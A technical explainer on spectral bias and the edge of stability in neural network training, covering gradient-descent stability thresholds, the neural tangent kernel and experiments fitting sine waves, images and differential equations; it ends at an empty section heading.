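# Spectral bias and the edge of stability as obstacles to training deep networks

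## Gradient descent, curvature and frequency

Spectral bias and the edge of stability are two regularities in how gradient descent trains neural networks. Spectral bias concerns what a network fits early and late in training. The edge of stability concerns how sharply curved the loss becomes during training, and how the optimiser behaves after that. Both are relevant to an old practical problem, which is that a deep network may train well at one learning rate and fail at a slightly larger one. Stating either effect exactly requires a little calculus and linear algebra.

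### The gradient step

A neural network is a function f(x; w) that turns an input x into an output, where w is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. In a fully connected network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, also counted as a weight, to each entry of the result. Every layer but the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Even a modest network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, layers of 400 and 200 units, and 10 outputs, has 396,210 weights.

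Training starts from random weights, the initialisation, and changes them so as to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) a common choice is half the sum of squared errors:

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

The gradient ∇L(w) lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

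wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

The factor η is the learning rate, or step size. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step. Practitioners almost always use a small random batch of examples for each gradient instead, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. The full-batch version is still the natural place to study instability because it has no sampling noise, so any jumps in the loss must come from the step size and the shape of the loss.

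### Curvature and the threshold 2/η

A gradient describes the slope at only one point. How far a step can safely go depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes.

Take a single weight x and the loss L(x) = ½a(x − x\*)², a parabola with its minimum at x\* and second derivative a. The gradient is a(x − x\*), and putting it into the gradient step gives

xₜ₊₁ − x\* = (xₜ − x\*) − ηa(xₜ − x\*) = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − x\*)

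Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − ηa, so after t steps the error is (1 − ηa)ᵗ times its initial value. If ηa is between 0 and 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηa = 1, it reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than one in size, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it after each step. Beneventano (2026) points out in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* that at exactly 2, the weight keeps jumping between its starting point and that point's reflection across the minimum. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last and the weight diverges.

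Gradient descent on the parabola therefore converges only if the curvature a is less than 2/η. This limit is the stability threshold, and a larger learning rate lowers it.

With two weights, x and y, the loss is a surface, such as the bowl L(x, y) = ½(20x² + y²), which is steep in the x direction and shallow in the y direction. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has 20 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. The Hessian's eigenvectors point along the axes of the bowl, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along those axes. Rotating the bowl by 30 degrees would change every entry of the matrix, but the eigenvalues would still be 20 and 1. The largest eigenvalue, here 20, is called the sharpness.

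Along the eigenvectors, the two-dimensional problem separates into two parabolas, each with its own factor 1 − ηa. The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* derives this for any number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the consequences by running gradient descent on a bowl with curvatures 20 and 1, at η = 0.09 and at η = 0.11. The table adds the borderline case and gives the size of the error after 20 steps as a multiple of the starting error.

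| η | Threshold 2/η | Factor, steep direction | Steep error after 20 steps | Factor, shallow direction | Shallow error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.80 | 0.012 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 20.0 | −1.00 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.20 | 38 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

At a learning rate of 0.09, the sharpness is below the threshold and both errors shrink. At 0.11, the sharpness is above the threshold, and the steep error grows 38-fold while the shallow one shrinks slightly faster than it did at 0.09. Gradient descent along the shallow direction alone would converge at any learning rate below 2, but both directions share one η, so the run diverges.

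The steepest direction thus limits the learning rate, and the shallowest direction determines how long training takes at that rate. The ratio of the two curvatures is the condition number, here 20. The best constant learning rate for the bowl is 2/(20 + 1), or about 0.095. At this rate the error in both directions shrinks to 19/21 of its size at each step, and a tenfold reduction takes 23 steps. With a condition number of 1,000, the same reduction takes about 1,150 steps even at the best learning rate. The best rate is about 5 per cent below the divergence threshold in the example, and 0.1 per cent below it at a condition number of 1,000. Anyone who wants to train quickly on a badly conditioned quadratic therefore has good reason to use a learning rate close to the threshold.

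The threshold depends on the optimiser. Polyak momentum, which adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one, diverges on a quadratic only when the sharpness exceeds (2 + 2β)/η. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.11 the threshold is 34.5, so momentum is stable on the bowl where plain gradient descent diverged.

A quadratic approximates a neural network's training loss near any given point, but not globally. The curvature matrix of that quadratic is the Hessian of the loss at that point, and the sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Some researchers use "sharpness" for quantities that they hope will predict performance on new data, but Cohen and colleagues make no such claim for theirs, and none is intended here. Some of the other eigenvalues can be negative. Along the direction of a negative eigenvalue a, 1 − ηa exceeds one, so the weights move away at any learning rate η, but the loss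 falls as they do.

Unlike the curvature of the bowl, the sharpness of a network changes as the weights move. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use the term "stable region" for the set of weights at which the sharpness is at most 2/η. Neural network training can leave this region, contrary to what traditional analyses of gradient descent assume, but it does not usually diverge. The quadratic calculation correctly predicts the start of an oscillation but cannot predict its end, because the curvature of a quadratic never changes.

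### Frequency

Spectral bias is a statement about frequencies, and the simplest way to give a function frequencies is to write it as a sum of sine waves. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, build their test functions this way, for an input z between 0 and 1:

λ(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ)

The frequency kᵢ is the number of full cycles a wave completes over the interval, the amplitude Aᵢ is its height, and the phase φᵢ shifts it sideways. Low-frequency waves make up the function's broad shape, and high-frequency waves make up its fine detail. One of their targets combines the frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points, so the lowest-frequency wave has 40 sample points per cycle and the highest-frequency wave has four.

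Fourier analysis recovers the amplitude of each frequency in a function from the function's values. A researcher can therefore stop training at any point, decompose the network's output, and compare it with the target one frequency at a time.

*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "frequency" for images. "Image frequency" is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A uniformly grey picture has only frequency zero, while a sharp edge contributes high frequencies. "Response frequency", the meaning that matters for spectral bias, is how fast a function's output changes as the input picture changes. The paper's example is a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each. The classifier is a function of 784 variables, one for each pixel's brightness. Its frequency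 along one of those variables measures how fast the output changes as that pixel alone gets brighter or darker.

Image frequency and response frequency can differ completely. A blurred picture has hardly any high image frequencies, but it may lie in a part of the input space where the classifier's output changes so rapidly that a tiny change to a few pixels flips the answer. Xu and colleagues mention adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause an error, as a case of high response frequency. The two meanings coincide for a coordinate network, which takes a position in a picture as input and outputs the brightness there, because the function it has to fit is the picture itself.

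Measuring response frequency in 784 dimensions is hard because a wave there has a direction as well as a rate. The number of possible waves grows exponentially with the dimension, which rules out a complete Fourier analysis. Xu and colleagues project the images onto the single direction in which they vary most and compute a one-dimensional Fourier transform along it. Rahaman and colleagues add to the target a radial wave, sin(k‖x‖), whose value depends only on the distance ‖x‖ of an image from the origin. This wave oscillates in every direction, and k sets its frequency. Both methods leave most of the Fourier space unexamined, so evidence on images is less direct than evidence on curves.

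### The neural tangent kernel

The Hessian describes training in terms of the weights, whereas frequencies are a property of the network's outputs. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which connects the two.

Suppose a gradient step corrects an error at one training input x′. All inputs share the same weights, so the output at any other input x moves as well. The NTK measures how strongly:

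K(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x; w)/∂wₚ) · (∂f(x′; w)/∂wₚ)

The sum is over all the weights, and it is large and positive if the weights that influence the output at x also influence the output at x′ in the same direction. For N training inputs and a single output, the values for all pairs of inputs form an N × N matrix. Its eigenvectors, called modes, are patterns of error across the training set, and each eigenvalue λ is the rate at which gradient descent removes that pattern. With squared loss and a fixed kernel, the error in a mode shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt) for very small steps, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. At an ordinary step size, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, as for the parabola.

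Fitting a straight line illustrates this. Let f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, with training inputs at ½ and −½. The derivatives with respect to the two weights are 1 and x, so K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. The kernel matrix has 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.75 off it. Its eigenvalue is 2 for an error that is the same at both points and 0.5 for an error that is equal in size but opposite in sign. Gradient descent with small steps therefore reduces an error in the line's height at four times the rate of an error in its slope.

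The Hessian of the squared loss for this line also has the eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. The sharpness is 2, and any learning rate above 1 makes training diverge in the height mode, which small steps fit fastest. For any model that is linear in its weights, the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so fast modes correspond to directions of high curvature.

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so their NTK is random at initialisation and changes during training, and it matches the Hessian only approximately. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel stays constant during training and the modes evolve independently. Much of the theory of spectral bias assumes this limit. The edge of stability is harder to study there because the Hessian, and therefore the sharpness, barely changes.

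### The two effects

Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is the tendency of networks to fit the low-frequency components of a target before the high-frequency ones. The edge of stability is the regime in which the sharpness has risen during training and hovers near the stability threshold. In this regime, the loss falls over many steps but not at every step.

Zhang, Shen and Xu (2026) write in *Multigrade Neural Network Approximation* that training all the layers of a deep network at once often leads to ill-conditioned loss surfaces and makes the result sensitive to the initialisation, the learning rate and the architecture. They say that spectral bias, short-term oscillations near the edge of stability, and vanishing or exploding gradients make these problems worse. This motivates their own training method. Many practitioners would recognise the problems, but the claim that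 spectral bias and the edge of stability are responsible for a good part of them needs closer examination.

In experiments that rescaled the initial weights by a factor α, *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) found that the largest learning rate at which training still converged grew in proportion to α. A learning rate that suits one initialisation can therefore be too large for another that differs only in scale. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024) reports experiments that trained one network many times from the same initial weights on the same data, varying only the learning rates of the input and output weights. The border between convergent and divergent runs was a fractal, with new structure at every magnification. The same held for other nonlinearities, for full-batch and minibatch training, and for grids of runs that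 varied the initialisation instead. Near such a border, a tiny change in the learning rate can determine whether a network trains.

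## Evidence that networks fit low frequencies first

The clearest evidence for spectral bias comes from experiments on curves, which two groups published within weeks of each other in mid-2018.

### Curves made of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent to train a six-layer ReLU network, with 256 units per layer, on their sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. During training, they divided the output's amplitude at each of the ten frequencies by the target's amplitude. A ratio of 0 means the wave is missing from the output, and 1 means it has reached its full height. They averaged these ratios over random phases.

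When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted them in order from the lowest frequency to the highest. In a second set of runs, the amplitude rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1. A missing wave of amplitude A adds A²/2 to the mean squared error, so the highest frequency initially contributed about 100 times as much to the loss as the lowest. The network still fitted the low frequencies first, so training was not simply removing the largest errors first.

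In the same paper, Rahaman and colleagues also tested networks that had finished training. They moved the weights a fixed distance in a random direction, measured how much of each wave's amplitude remained, and averaged the results over 100 directions. High-frequency waves lost their amplitude under much smaller disturbances than low-frequency waves did. They conclude that fine detail requires weights that are closely tuned to one another, and that only a small volume of weight space meets this requirement. Because the test measures the robustness of a finished fit, it supports the experiments on learning order only indirectly.

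The second group, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, gave the effect its other name, the frequency principle. Their main target was a staircase: they took sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x) and rounded every value to the nearest multiple of 2. For each frequency k they tracked the relative error

Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − ŷ(k)| / |ŷ(k)|

where ŷ(k) and ĥ(k) are the Fourier coefficients of the target and of the network's output. The main peaks converged strictly from low to high frequency, although here too the higher waves were taller.

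This network used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of the ReLU. Xu, Zhang and Xiao found the same order with both functions, in networks with one to tens of hidden layers, and with plain gradient descent, its minibatch version and Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025), a later review of networks that solve differential equations, adds quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS to the list of optimisers with this order. Those methods approximately correct for the curvature of the loss, so such a correction does not necessarily remove the bias.

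Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, repeated the ten-wave experiment with the same kind of network and the same ten frequencies, using amplitudes between 0.08 and 1.2. After 60,000 iterations, the mean squared error still averaged 0.20, equal to the error from leaving out one wave of amplitude 0.63. The network fit the high-frequency waves especially poorly.

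### Substitutes for the Fourier transform

Evidence from image classifiers relies on substitutes for a full Fourier analysis. In 2018, Xu and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both a fully connected network and a convolutional one fitted low frequencies first along the direction in which the images varied most. In their 2019 paper, they found the same with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and saw similar behaviour in the other directions they tried.

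Because a few directions cover so little of the space, the 2019 paper adds a second method, which splits the labels into a smooth part and a remainder. The smooth part at image xᵢ is a weighted average of the labels of all the training images, with the weight of image xⱼ proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2δ)

Nearby images dominate the average, so it keeps whatever changes slowly across the space of images. The remainder is the high-frequency part. The researchers split the network's outputs in the same way and computed a relative error for each part. Changing δ moves the border between low and high frequencies. They stated in advance that the principle would fail if the low-frequency error did not stay below the high-frequency error.

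The smooth part converged much faster than the high-frequency part on MNIST with a fully connected network, and on CIFAR-10 with both a small convolutional network and VGG16, a much deeper one. The filter covers all directions at once but reduces them to two bands, so the average could hide a few directions in which high frequencies converged first.

In their MNIST experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two digits apart, adding their radial wave to the labels as noise. To see whether the network had learned the noise, they scored it on held-out images with clean labels.

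The stronger the low-frequency noise in the training labels, the worse the network's best score. With high-frequency noise, the error on clean labels fell early in training to a minimum that hardly depended on the strength of the noise, then rose again. The paper's explanation is that the network first fitted the true labels, which vary slowly, and fitted the noise only later.

To check this, they used the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel as a proxy for frequency in the images. These eigenfunctions are patterns over the data set that resemble sine waves and oscillate faster as their eigenvalues fall. By this measure, the network matched the clean target at about the 200th iteration, when its error on clean labels was lowest. It then fit the faster patterns that made up the noise.

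Xu and his colleagues object in both papers that added noise contaminates the labels, and in the later one they note that the MNIST test covered only a fairly shallow, fully connected network with squared loss. The objection to noise has some merit, since a network trained on noisy labels is solving an artificial problem. But networks also fit low frequencies first under the filtering method, which leaves the labels unchanged, so noise cannot be the source of the effect.

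### Larger image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the label-noise test to all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and to more accurate networks. Each clean label is a list of ten probabilities, with 1 for the correct class. They spread a share S(x) of that probability evenly over the ten classes, with S(x) varying as a radial wave across the space of images. Once a network has fitted this wave, it predicts the altered labels of held-out images better than the clean ones, so the difference between the two losses shows when and how well the network has learned a given frequency.

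The networks fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately. One wide convolutional network began to fit a wave with a frequency of 0.04 only after about 150 passes through the training data. The networks did not learn some of the highest frequencies tested, which went up to 0.1, within 250 passes. Larger networks fitted a given frequency more easily than smaller ones.

This test needs a new training run for every frequency, and because it alters the labels, it cannot isolate the influence of the training data. The paper's second method works on any trained network. It blends one held-out image into another in 50 to 100 steps and records the network's output at each step. A one-dimensional Fourier transform of these outputs gives the share of amplitude above a cut-off frequency. The researchers validated this measure on functions of known frequency, then applied it to thousands of pairs of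 images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

During training on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share rose along paths between images of different classes, as spectral bias would suggest, but fell along paths between images of the same class. The networks thus fit low frequencies first and high frequencies later as they sharpened the boundaries between classes, while the function became smoother within each class. The gap between the two kinds of path was wider in more accurate networks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Any measure that averages over the whole input space mixes these two trends.

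The blended images are a weakness of the method, because classifiers do not normally have to handle a half-and-half mixture of a frog and a truck. The function could behave differently along paths of realistic images.

Image data raise another difficulty because networks also learn in a second order, unrelated to the frequencies of the target. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. They proved that, with wide enough layers, these networks converge exponentially faster along the directions in which the input images vary most. This order does not depend on the labels. They also found signs of the same order in ordinary convolutional networks, most clearly early in training.

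In natural photographs, the directions of greatest variation correspond roughly to low image frequencies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 networks most easily learn functions of these frequencies. This is weak evidence for spectral bias in particular, because Hacohen and Weinshall's effect, in which networks learn fastest along the directions of greatest variation, would produce the same result. Measurements along the direction of greatest variation have a related problem, because this effect makes learning fastest there.

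### Solvers for differential equations

The solution of a differential equation is often a function of only one or two variables, so a direct Fourier transform is possible again. One test case in the 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues is Poisson's equation in one dimension,

−u″(x) = g(x)

with u = 0 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1. They chose g as a sum of four sine waves, the fastest of which was sin(24x), and trained a network to minimise an energy whose minimum is the solution. The relative errors at the three main peaks of the solution's spectrum fell in order from low to high frequency.

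They then solved the same equation with the Jacobi method, a classical procedure that repeatedly recomputes each value on a grid from its neighbours. High frequencies converged first, the opposite of the network's order. The equation and its solution were the same in both cases, so the order must come from the method of solution.

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a more common design for such problems. Its loss penalises the network wherever its output violates the equation, so the loss contains derivatives of the output. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its amplitude by k, which gives high frequencies more weight. Xu and colleagues write in their 2025 review that this can help the network fit high frequencies faster but risks making training unstable, and that PINNs generally still fit low frequencies first. They add that the field lacks a rigorous comparison of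 the different ways to set up the loss.

### Neural operators and the flat error floor

Each network in the previous examples represents one solution. A neural operator maps one function to another, for example any right-hand side g to the matching solution u, so it can solve a new problem without further training. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained several neural operators on Poisson's equation with 128 grid points and measured the error at each wavenumber (spatial frequency).

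Two of their models were dense networks that act directly on the grid values. Two others were Fourier neural operators, which split the input into waves, apply separate weights to each wavenumber and transform the result back. Each design came in a linear and a nonlinear version. The right-hand sides were either smooth, with little energy at high wavenumbers, or "white", with equal energy at every wavenumber.

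| Model | Error with smooth inputs | How that error varied with wavenumber | Training loss with white inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Fourier operator | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Jagged, rising | Still falling at the end |
| Nonlinear Fourier operator | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Almost flat | Levelled off |
| Linear dense network | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Flat | Reached machine precision |
| Nonlinear dense network | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Flat | Levelled off |

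The dense networks' absolute error was the same size at all wavenumbers except the lowest, but the true solution shrinks quickly as the wavenumber k rises. The relative error, the usual measure of spectral bias, therefore grew as k⁴ with smooth inputs and as k² with white ones. By the paper's formulas, the nonlinear dense network's error with smooth inputs matches the true signal near wavenumber 7 and is about 16 times the signal at wavenumber 14.

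The dense networks did not learn high wavenumbers later than low ones, although that result looks like severe spectral bias. All wavenumbers beyond the point where the error overtakes the signal reached their final error at essentially the same training step. In the Fourier operators, these times differed by about a factor of ten. The linear Fourier operator with smooth inputs most clearly showed the textbook pattern, in which each wavenumber has its own rate and the high ones are slowest. That model learned high wavenumbers slowly because the training data rarely contained them.

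These results call for some caution about earlier experiments that relied on relative error. If the error is equal at all frequencies but the target has little high-frequency content, the relative error is larger at high frequencies, which makes the network appear to fit low frequencies first. This could affect the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, because low frequencies dominate the labels along the directions that Xu and colleagues examined. The criticism applies much less to the sine-wave experiments, where the high-frequency waves had amplitudes at least as large as the low-frequency ones and the network still fitted them last.

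### Forecasts of chaotic systems

Networks that forecast weather or turbulence usually predict one time step, then use that output as the input for the next. Small errors compound, and fine structures often go wrong first. Chakraborty and colleagues measured this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional test for forecasting chaos. They trained a recurrent network with squared error and compared its forecasts with the true solution.

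The forecasts had a point-by-point root-mean-square error of 0.21, but the relative error in how their energy was distributed over wavenumbers was about 2,283, with a large spread between runs. A forecast with no fine structure would have a relative error of only 1 at the affected wavenumbers, so the network must have produced far too much energy at some scales, where the true solution has almost none. This excess resembles the flat error floor in the neural operators, and it barely affects the point-by-point error because the energies involved are so small. Adding a penalty for spectral errors to the loss reduced the relative error in the energy distribution to 0.36.

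In two-dimensional turbulence, a convolutional network trained with squared error became unstable over long forecasts. Two other models, which learn a rate of change and integrate it over time, stayed stable but lost the small-scale structures. A larger network for three-dimensional turbulence did better. The researchers describe its spectral bias as minimal, although its forecasts looked slightly blurred after five steps. They attribute the improvement to the number of weights, which would fit the finding that larger image classifiers learn high frequencies more readily.

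Chakraborty and colleagues say that the bias arises in general because low-frequency errors dominate the loss early in training, so gradient descent removes them first. This may well contribute in turbulence, where most of the energy is at large scales. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Rahaman and colleagues saw the same order when high frequencies dominated the loss. Forecasts test learning order only indirectly, since errors that compound over many steps can damage fine structures that the network had learned reasonably well.

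### Where the order weakens or fails

Large initial weights are the best documented exception to learning low frequencies first in ordinary networks. The usual experiments start from small random weights, so the network's initial output is nearly flat. Xu and colleagues fitted a staircase version of a straight line and compared initial weights with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. With the larger weights, the output fluctuated strongly before training, and they could no longer see a clear order from low to high frequencies. Both networks fitted the training points, but the one with large initial weights kept much of its initial fluctuation between those points.

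The strength of the bias also depends on the network's design and the shape of the data. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, a physics paper from 2026, describes the bias as weaker for ReLU networks, whose output can have kinks, than for networks built from smooth functions. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a complicated curve or surface. A function can oscillate rapidly along a winding curve and still vary slowly across the space around it.

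Ainslie and colleagues consider a simple model, a sum of fixed sine waves with adjustable amplitudes. If the sample points keep the waves orthogonal, gradient descent learns every frequency at the same rate. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, study the wider family of models that add up fixed functions of any kind, and prove conditions under which one frequency takes longer to learn than another. In common cases the higher frequency is slower, but they stress that lower frequencies do not always converge faster.

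Wang and Gu also separate two causes of a large high-frequency error. The model may be learning that frequency slowly, or may be unable to represent it. Longer training helps only in the first case. One of the operators that Ainslie and colleagues tested had trainable weights for only the lowest 32 wavenumbers, so training could not have reduced its error above that limit. High-frequency error often remains after a network's loss levels off, and the cause can't be identified from the loss curve alone.

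## Why low frequencies are fitted first

The most precise explanation of spectral bias comes from the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For simple networks, it predicts how many times longer a high frequency takes to learn than a low one. A looser explanation starts from the Fourier transform of the network's output and applies to ReLU networks of any width.

### One rate for each mode

Let uᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ be the error at training input xᵢ, so that the squared loss is L = ½ Σᵢ uᵢ². If the steps are very small, each weight moves continuously against its own component of the gradient:

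dwₚ/dt = −∂L/∂wₚ = −Σⱼ uⱼ ∂f(xⱼ; w)/∂wₚ

The labels stay the same, so the error at xᵢ changes only because the output there changes. The chain rule adds up the effects of all the weights:

duᵢ/dt = Σₚ (∂f(xᵢ; w)/∂wₚ)(dwₚ/dt) = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) uⱼ

The sum over the weights is exactly the NTK. If u is the vector of errors and K is the matrix of kernel values, the equation becomes du/dt = −Ku. Xu and colleagues give this derivation in their 2025 review. It holds for a network of any width, as long as K is computed at the current weights.

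The next step needs a kernel that stays fixed. K is symmetric, so any error pattern is a sum of its eigenvectors vₘ with coefficients cₘ. Substituting this sum gives a separate equation for each mode:

dcₘ/dt = −λₘcₘ, and therefore cₘ(t) = cₘ(0) e^(−λₘt)

Reducing a mode's error to a fraction ε of its starting size takes time ln(1/ε)/λₘ, regardless of that size. This is consistent with the sine-wave experiments, in which networks fitted the high-frequency waves last even when those waves had the largest amplitudes.

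Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks fit the target's component along each eigenfunction of the kernel at a separate rate.

### Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues

Multiplying an error pattern by K replaces the error at each input with a weighted sum of the errors at all inputs, and nearby inputs usually get the most weight. Neighbouring errors have the same sign and add up if the pattern varies slowly, but mostly cancel if it varies quickly, because positive and negative errors then lie close together. Smooth patterns therefore have larger eigenvalues.

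Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle. The kernel there depends only on the angle θ between two inputs, so its modes are sine and cosine waves. For a two-layer ReLU network with biases (the constants added to each unit's input), in which only the first layer learns, the kernel is

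K(θ) = (1 + cos θ)(π − |θ|) / 4π

The eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles around the circle is proportional to 1/k² for odd k ≥ 3. For even k, it is proportional to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)², which is nearly the same.

A wave of frequency 25 therefore takes 25 times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 5. By the time the network has cut the error at frequency 5 to 5 per cent of its initial value, 89 per cent of the error at frequency 25 remains.

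To test the prediction, Basri and his co-authors trained networks on one pure wave at a time and recorded how long each took to reach an error of 5 per cent. The time grew as k to the power 1.94 in a two-layer network with biases and 4,000 hidden units. The exponent was also 1.94 in a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, and 2.11 in a residual network, where shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. The theory does not formally cover the two deeper networks, so their agreement with it is good evidence for it. The researchers scaled the predicted curves to fit the data, so the test shows how learning times grow with k, not whether the theory predicts their absolute length.

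The formula matches another example in the same paper less well. A network trained on the sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000, or 440 times as many. The eigenvalues for these frequencies differ by a factor of about 15, which is far too small to explain that difference, even if the two times reflect somewhat different standards of fit.

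The kernel also predicts a case in which a lower frequency is harder to learn than a higher one. A two-layer ReLU network without biases cannot represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards, because the ReLU of z equals half of z plus half of |z|. On the circle, the first term contributes only frequency 1 and the second only even frequencies. The kernel's eigenvalues for the missing odd frequencies are therefore zero, and in the experiments the bias-free network failed to learn these frequencies but learned the even ones in the usual order.

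For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, the modes are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves. Bietti and Mairal (2019) proved in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* that the nonzero eigenvalues of a two-layer ReLU network fall as 1/k^d when k is large. By this rule, frequency 25 takes 5^d times as long to learn as frequency 5, which is 125 times as long in three dimensions and nearly ten million times as long in ten. The ten-dimensional figure is only a rough indication, since the rule describes the limit of high frequencies. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that the eigenvalues of deeper networks with biases fall no faster than 1/k^d, so adding layers does not worsen the rate.

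### The smoothness of the activation

The kernel on the circle has a sharp corner at θ = 0, which causes the 1/k² rate. Without the corner, the kernel's high-frequency content would fall off faster. The corner comes from the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. This jump appears in the derivatives of the output with respect to the first-layer weights, and the NTK is built from products of those derivatives.

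If only the last layer learns, the relevant derivatives contain the ReLU itself, which has a kink but no jump. This makes the kernel smoother, and its eigenvalues fall faster, as 1/k^(d+2), according to *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026). In three dimensions, the learning times for frequencies 25 and 5 then differ by a factor of 3,125 instead of 125.

Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect for one-dimensional inputs in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They fixed the inner weights of a ReLU network so that its n kinks were evenly spaced, and trained only the output weights. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grew as n⁴, so doubling the width makes the slowest mode about 16 times slower relative to the fastest. Their analysis holds for any width, and they also used it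 to find a tent-shaped activation that keeps the ratio bounded.

The tanh function has no kink at all, and its high-frequency content falls exponentially. Xu and colleagues calculate the Fourier transform of a one-hidden-layer tanh network. In a unit whose input weight is w, the amplitude at frequency k is proportional to

1 / sinh(πk / 2|w|)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially for large arguments. With w = 1, frequency 5 has about 1/560 of the amplitude of frequency 1. With w = 10, it has about 1/5.5. The same factor appears in the gradient, so when the input weights are small, low-frequency errors almost entirely determine how the weights move. This also helps explain why the order disappeared in the experiment that started from large random weights.

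### The Fourier transform of a ReLU network

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides and is linear within each region. Rahaman and colleagues used this structure to derive the Fourier transform of a ReLU network of any width and depth. With d inputs, the amplitude at frequency k falls as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but it can fall as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between regions. With one input, the rate is always 1/k².

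These rates are for a network with fixed weights. Training changes the constant in front, which is at most the number of linear regions times the network's steepest slope. That slope is at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms (a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). Gradient descent changes the weights gradually, so the upper limit on high-frequency amplitudes also rises gradually. In the sine-wave experiments, the spectral norms increased as the network fitted higher frequencies.

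A wave of frequency 50 has slopes ten times as steep as a wave of frequency 5 with the same height, and it needs about ten times as many linear pieces. The product of slope and number of pieces is therefore about 100 times as large, which just offsets the 1/k² decay. However, a deep network can increase its slopes tenfold without much growth in any one layer. With six weight matrices, increasing each spectral norm by 47 per cent would be enough.

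An upper limit on an amplitude also doesn't determine when the network will reach it, so Rahaman and his co-authors make a second argument, about the speed of learning. They show that the derivative of the amplitude with respect to the weights falls at most one power of k more slowly than the amplitude, so with one input it falls at least as fast as 1/k. The NTK adds up squares of such derivatives, and squaring 1/k gives the 1/k² rate found on the circle. In both explanations, therefore, high frequencies are learned slowly because a small change in the weights has only a small effect on the high-frequency part of the output.

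### Uneven and curved data

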